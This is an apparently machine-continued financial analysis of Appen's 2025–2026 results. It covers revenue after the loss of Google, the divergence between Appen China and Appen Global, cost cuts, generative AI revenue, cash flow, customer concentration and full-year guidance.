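In 2025 Appen lost its last $13.4 million of revenue from Google and gained $9.9 million from other customers, so total revenue fell by $3.5 million. Excluding Google, revenue grew 16% in 2024 but much more slowly in 2025.

The $9.9 million gain came entirely from Appen China, which added $44.0 million in 2025. Appen Global shrank by $34.1 million, even with Google excluded.

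Growth picked up in 2026. First-half revenue was $119.9 million, up 17.5% from a year earlier. Neither period included revenue from Google, so the comparison needs no adjustment. With a stronger third quarter, Appen's revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 comes to about $267 million, slightly less than in 2023 and far below the $440 million of 2021.

### Appen outside China

Appen Global's revenue excluding Google fell from about $162 million in 2024 to $127.9 million in 2025. (Appen prints the 2024 figure as $160.2 million, which matches neither the group total nor the 21.1% decline given beside it.) It was $43.7 million in the first half of 2026. Appen's *Investor Presentation* (2026) has the quarterly figures, in millions of dollars:

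| Quarter | Revenue | Underlying EBITDA |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 31.6 | −1.1 |
| Q2 2025 | 28.2 | −2.5 |
| Q3 2025 | 26.6 | −0.8 |
| Q4 2025 | 41.4 | 10.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 19.9 | −3.1 |
| Q2 2026 | 23.8 | −1.3 |

The last quarter of 2025 was by far the best. Revenue rose 56% in three months, mostly because of new projects, including a generative AI project worth more than $10 million that grew faster than Appen had expected. Appen Global lost $4.4 million over the first three quarters, so all of its profit for the year came from the fourth.

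Revenue then fell by more than half in the first quarter of 2026. Appen (2026) attributed the weak quarter to "typical seasonality" and the nature of project-based work. Seasonality is part of the explanation, since Appen Global's revenue also fell by about a third between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, judging by the totals in Appen (2025). But first-quarter revenue was also 37% lower than a year earlier, which seasonality cannot explain.

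A slowdown in the new projects probably explains why Appen Global's revenue fell after the fourth quarter. Appen said in February 2026 that the $10 million project had continued into the new year, but its first-half results do not mention it. Appen Global's revenue had jumped by $14.8 million in the fourth quarter. If the projects behind that jump had continued at the same pace, revenue from all its other work would have had to shrink from $26.6 million to about $5 million in the next quarter. A sharp slowdown in the new projects is much more likely.

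Management emphasises the second quarter of 2026, when Appen Global's revenue grew 20% from the first quarter, or 65% excluding its largest client. Appen links this growth to projects for some of the period's most innovative AI releases. It also says the volume of traditional work has stabilised.

The 65% is encouraging, but it means the largest client did much worse than the rest. If that client provided half of Appen Global's revenue in the first quarter, for example, its spending must have fallen by about a quarter in the second. Growth among smaller clients would make Appen safer in the long run, but for now a drop in one client's spending can still offset much of that growth.

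### Cost cuts

Appen has cut costs outside China roughly in line with revenue. Appen Global's operating expenses, which exclude crowd workers and other direct project staff, fell 35%, from $34.7 million in the first half of 2024 to $22.5 million in the first half of 2026.

Part of this came from a programme that Appen announced in August 2025 to save about $10 million a year through technology and automation. Appen completed the programme by the end of the year. The savings are net of the cost of more than 20 new hires in project delivery and sales. Vanessa Liu, who became chair in January 2026, credited AI with automating many repeatable functions.

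Appen has not shown how much of the saving came from automation and how much from the division having less work, and so needing fewer people to manage it. Spending on product development also fell, by 20.5% to $7.5 million in the first half of 2026. Appen says its engineers are producing as much as before for less money.

The cuts have so far offset only part of the effect of falling revenue, and Appen Global remains unprofitable. Its operating expenses were $6.6 million lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but its loss grew by $0.9 million, to $4.5 million, because the lost revenue had contributed more to profit than the cuts saved.

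Appen now plans to save another $12 million a year, with about 70% of the cuts due by the end of 2026 and the rest by March 2027. The saving is more than a quarter of Appen Global's current operating expenses. If all of it had been in place in the first half of 2026, it would have turned the $4.5 million loss into a profit of about $1.5 million. Appen says its earlier cuts have not affected operations and that the new ones will not affect quality or speed. Avoiding such effects will get harder with each round of cuts, especially as the newer projects need more technical staff than search ratings did.

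### Is generative AI driving the growth?

On the call for the 2025 results, Kolln described generative AI as "a clear growth driver for the market", according to Stock Alarm's transcript. Generative AI's share of Appen's revenue rose from 22% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, reaching 44.1% in the fourth quarter. In the first half of 2026 the share was 29.0%, lower than in that quarter but higher than the 24.6% of a year earlier.

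Appen earned about $32 million from generative AI in the last three months of 2025 and about $35 million in the first six months of 2026. That six-month figure was about $10 million more than in the first half of 2025, and the increase made up a little over half of the group's revenue growth. Revenue from everything else rose by about $8 million.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Appen's explanation for its growth in China. Management attributes Appen China's $34.0 million revenue increase between the same two half-years to generative AI projects. But the $35 million of generative AI revenue would be less than half of Appen China's revenue even if Appen had earned all of it there. Generative AI could explain the whole increase only if Appen China had almost no generative AI revenue in early 2025 and Appen Global had almost none in early 2026, yet Appen reported generative AI projects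 in both businesses.

The most likely explanation is that the 29.0% covers less than management means by "generative AI" elsewhere. Appen reports the figure without defining the category. It might, for instance, count recordings for a voice model as speech data, or the testing of a Chinese company's app in Brazil as search relevance.

Generative AI revenue, whatever Appen includes in it, has followed Appen Global's revenue more closely than Appen China's. It rose from about $19 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $32 million in the fourth, while Appen Global's total revenue rose by $14.8 million and Appen China's by only $3.4 million. In early 2026, generative AI revenue fell along with Appen Global's, while Appen China kept growing. The published shares of revenue from generative AI are therefore good evidence that it caused Appen Global's surge, but they are little help in explaining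 Appen China's growth.

### Profit and cash

Appen's underlying EBITDA before currency effects recovered from a loss of $20.4 million in 2023 to profits of $3.5 million in 2024 and $12.2 million in 2025. It was $5.3 million in the first half of 2026, compared with a loss of $2.2 million a year earlier.

Appen's net result, which includes all costs, has been slower to improve. The company lost $20.0 million in 2024 and $21.8 million in 2025. The 2025 loss includes $27.5 million of amortisation, an accounting charge that spreads the cost of software and similar assets over several years.

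In the first half of 2026, Appen's net loss shrank to $4.5 million from $19.3 million. About half of the improvement came from lower depreciation and amortisation, mainly because Appen had almost finished writing off software from past acquisitions. Most of the rest came from better trading.

Underlying EBITDA also leaves out much of what Appen spends on its own software. Accounting rules let a company treat the cost of new features as an asset, so the cost reduces profit later as amortisation, which EBITDA excludes. Appen treated $5.6 million of product development this way in the first half of 2026, slightly more than its entire underlying EBITDA for the period. In 2025 it treated $11.5 million this way, against underlying EBITDA of $12.2 million. If this spending were counted as a running cost, Appen would have roughly broken even on this measure in both periods.

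Cash fell by $15.1 million in six months, from $59.8 million to $44.7 million, with nearly all of the drop in the second quarter. Operations used $4.1 million. A year earlier they had brought in $13.2 million, though a large customer's late payment had raised that figure. Appen spent another $9.2 million on software, equipment and new facilities in China, and $2.7 million on leases.

Growth in China is one reason for the outflow. Appen pays its workers before its customers pay Appen, and Chinese customers take longer to pay than those elsewhere. The amount customers owed, including for work not yet billed, rose by $14 million in the half. If they pay on time, Appen will recover much of the cash, but it will need to keep funding the gap between paying workers and being paid for as long as its Chinese business grows.

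Appen has no debt, and its directors concluded from 18-month cash forecasts that it could meet its obligations. It paid no interim dividend.

### Dependence on five customers

Appen's five largest customers provided 67.9% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 71.4% a year earlier and 77.1% in the first half of 2023. Revenue from the top five still grew by about $8 million over the last year, while revenue from all other customers grew by about $9 million, or roughly 32%, from a much smaller base.

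Appen has reduced its dependence on its largest customers, but only modestly. The top five customers each bring in about $16 million per half-year on average, three times Appen's underlying EBITDA for the same period. Losing one of them could easily push the company back into a loss, depending on how profitable the work was and how quickly Appen could cut costs.

### What the fourth quarter must bring

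Appen released its third-quarter figures on 29 October 2026. Revenue was $73.9 million, up 34% from a year earlier, and underlying EBITDA was $10.3 million, up from $1.0 million, according to Quartr's summary. Gross margin was 43.3%, compared with 36.7% in the first half. Appen Global usually has higher margins than Appen China, so a recovery at Appen Global may have helped raise the gross margin, but sales of prebuilt datasets could also have raised it.

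Appen kept its 2026 guidance of $270–300 million in revenue and an underlying EBITDA margin of about 5–10%, and expects revenue to finish in the lower half of that range. It had earned $193.8 million in revenue by the end of September, so it would need another $76.2–91.2 million in the fourth quarter to finish there.

The bottom of the range looks achievable. It requires only 3% more revenue than in the third quarter and 4% more than in the fourth quarter of 2025, and Appen Global's work is usually concentrated in the second half of the year. Reaching $285 million, the middle of the full range, would require revenue to grow 23% in a single quarter.

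The profit target is easier to meet. Appen expects a margin in the upper half of its range, or at least 7.5%. On revenue of $270 million, that would require about $4.6 million of underlying EBITDA in the fourth quarter, less than half of what Appen made in the third.

In August 2025 Appen reaffirmed its revenue guidance of $235–260 million for the year and expected to land near the low end. Revenue came to $230.8 million, below the range, despite the exceptional fourth quarter. Management often points out that large projects can start at short notice, but they can also start late or end early, which is a reason for caution about revenue.

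### Investors' doubts

Like its projects, Appen's share price has moved abruptly. According to The Motley Fool Australia's *Why are Appen shares rocketing 32% on Thursday?* (2026), the shares rose 32% on 29 January 2026, the day Appen reported its strong fourth quarter. Three months later they fell 28% in response to the first-quarter update. The Motley Fool Australia's *Why Appen shares just crashed 28% despite a return to growth* (2026) pointed to the uneven business outside China and suggested that unchanged guidance had disappointed the market.

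InvestSMART's *Appen Limited* page shows another swing in the share price later in the year. The shares were at A$0.865 when Appen released its second-quarter report in July, A$1.45 when it published its half-year results in August, and A$1.275 when the third-quarter update came out. They later slipped to A$1.04, despite the jump in profit. At that price the company was worth A$279 million, or about US$190 million at the mid-year exchange rate, which is less than its revenue for 2025.

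Such a low valuation suggests that investors doubt the revenue will last or ever produce much profit. Their caution is reasonable even though Appen has grown without Google, cut its costs and found new customers. Appen Global lost half its revenue in one quarter, and the group spent most of its underlying EBITDA in 2025 on developing software.

Appen may also be growing more slowly than its market. Kolln said in August 2026 that the AI market "continues to grow rapidly", but Appen grew only 4.5% in 2025. Its revenue outside China fell by a fifth, so it probably lost market share to rivals there. Appen grew much faster in the third quarter of 2026, at 34%, but whether it is now catching up depends on how fast its competitors grew in that quarter.
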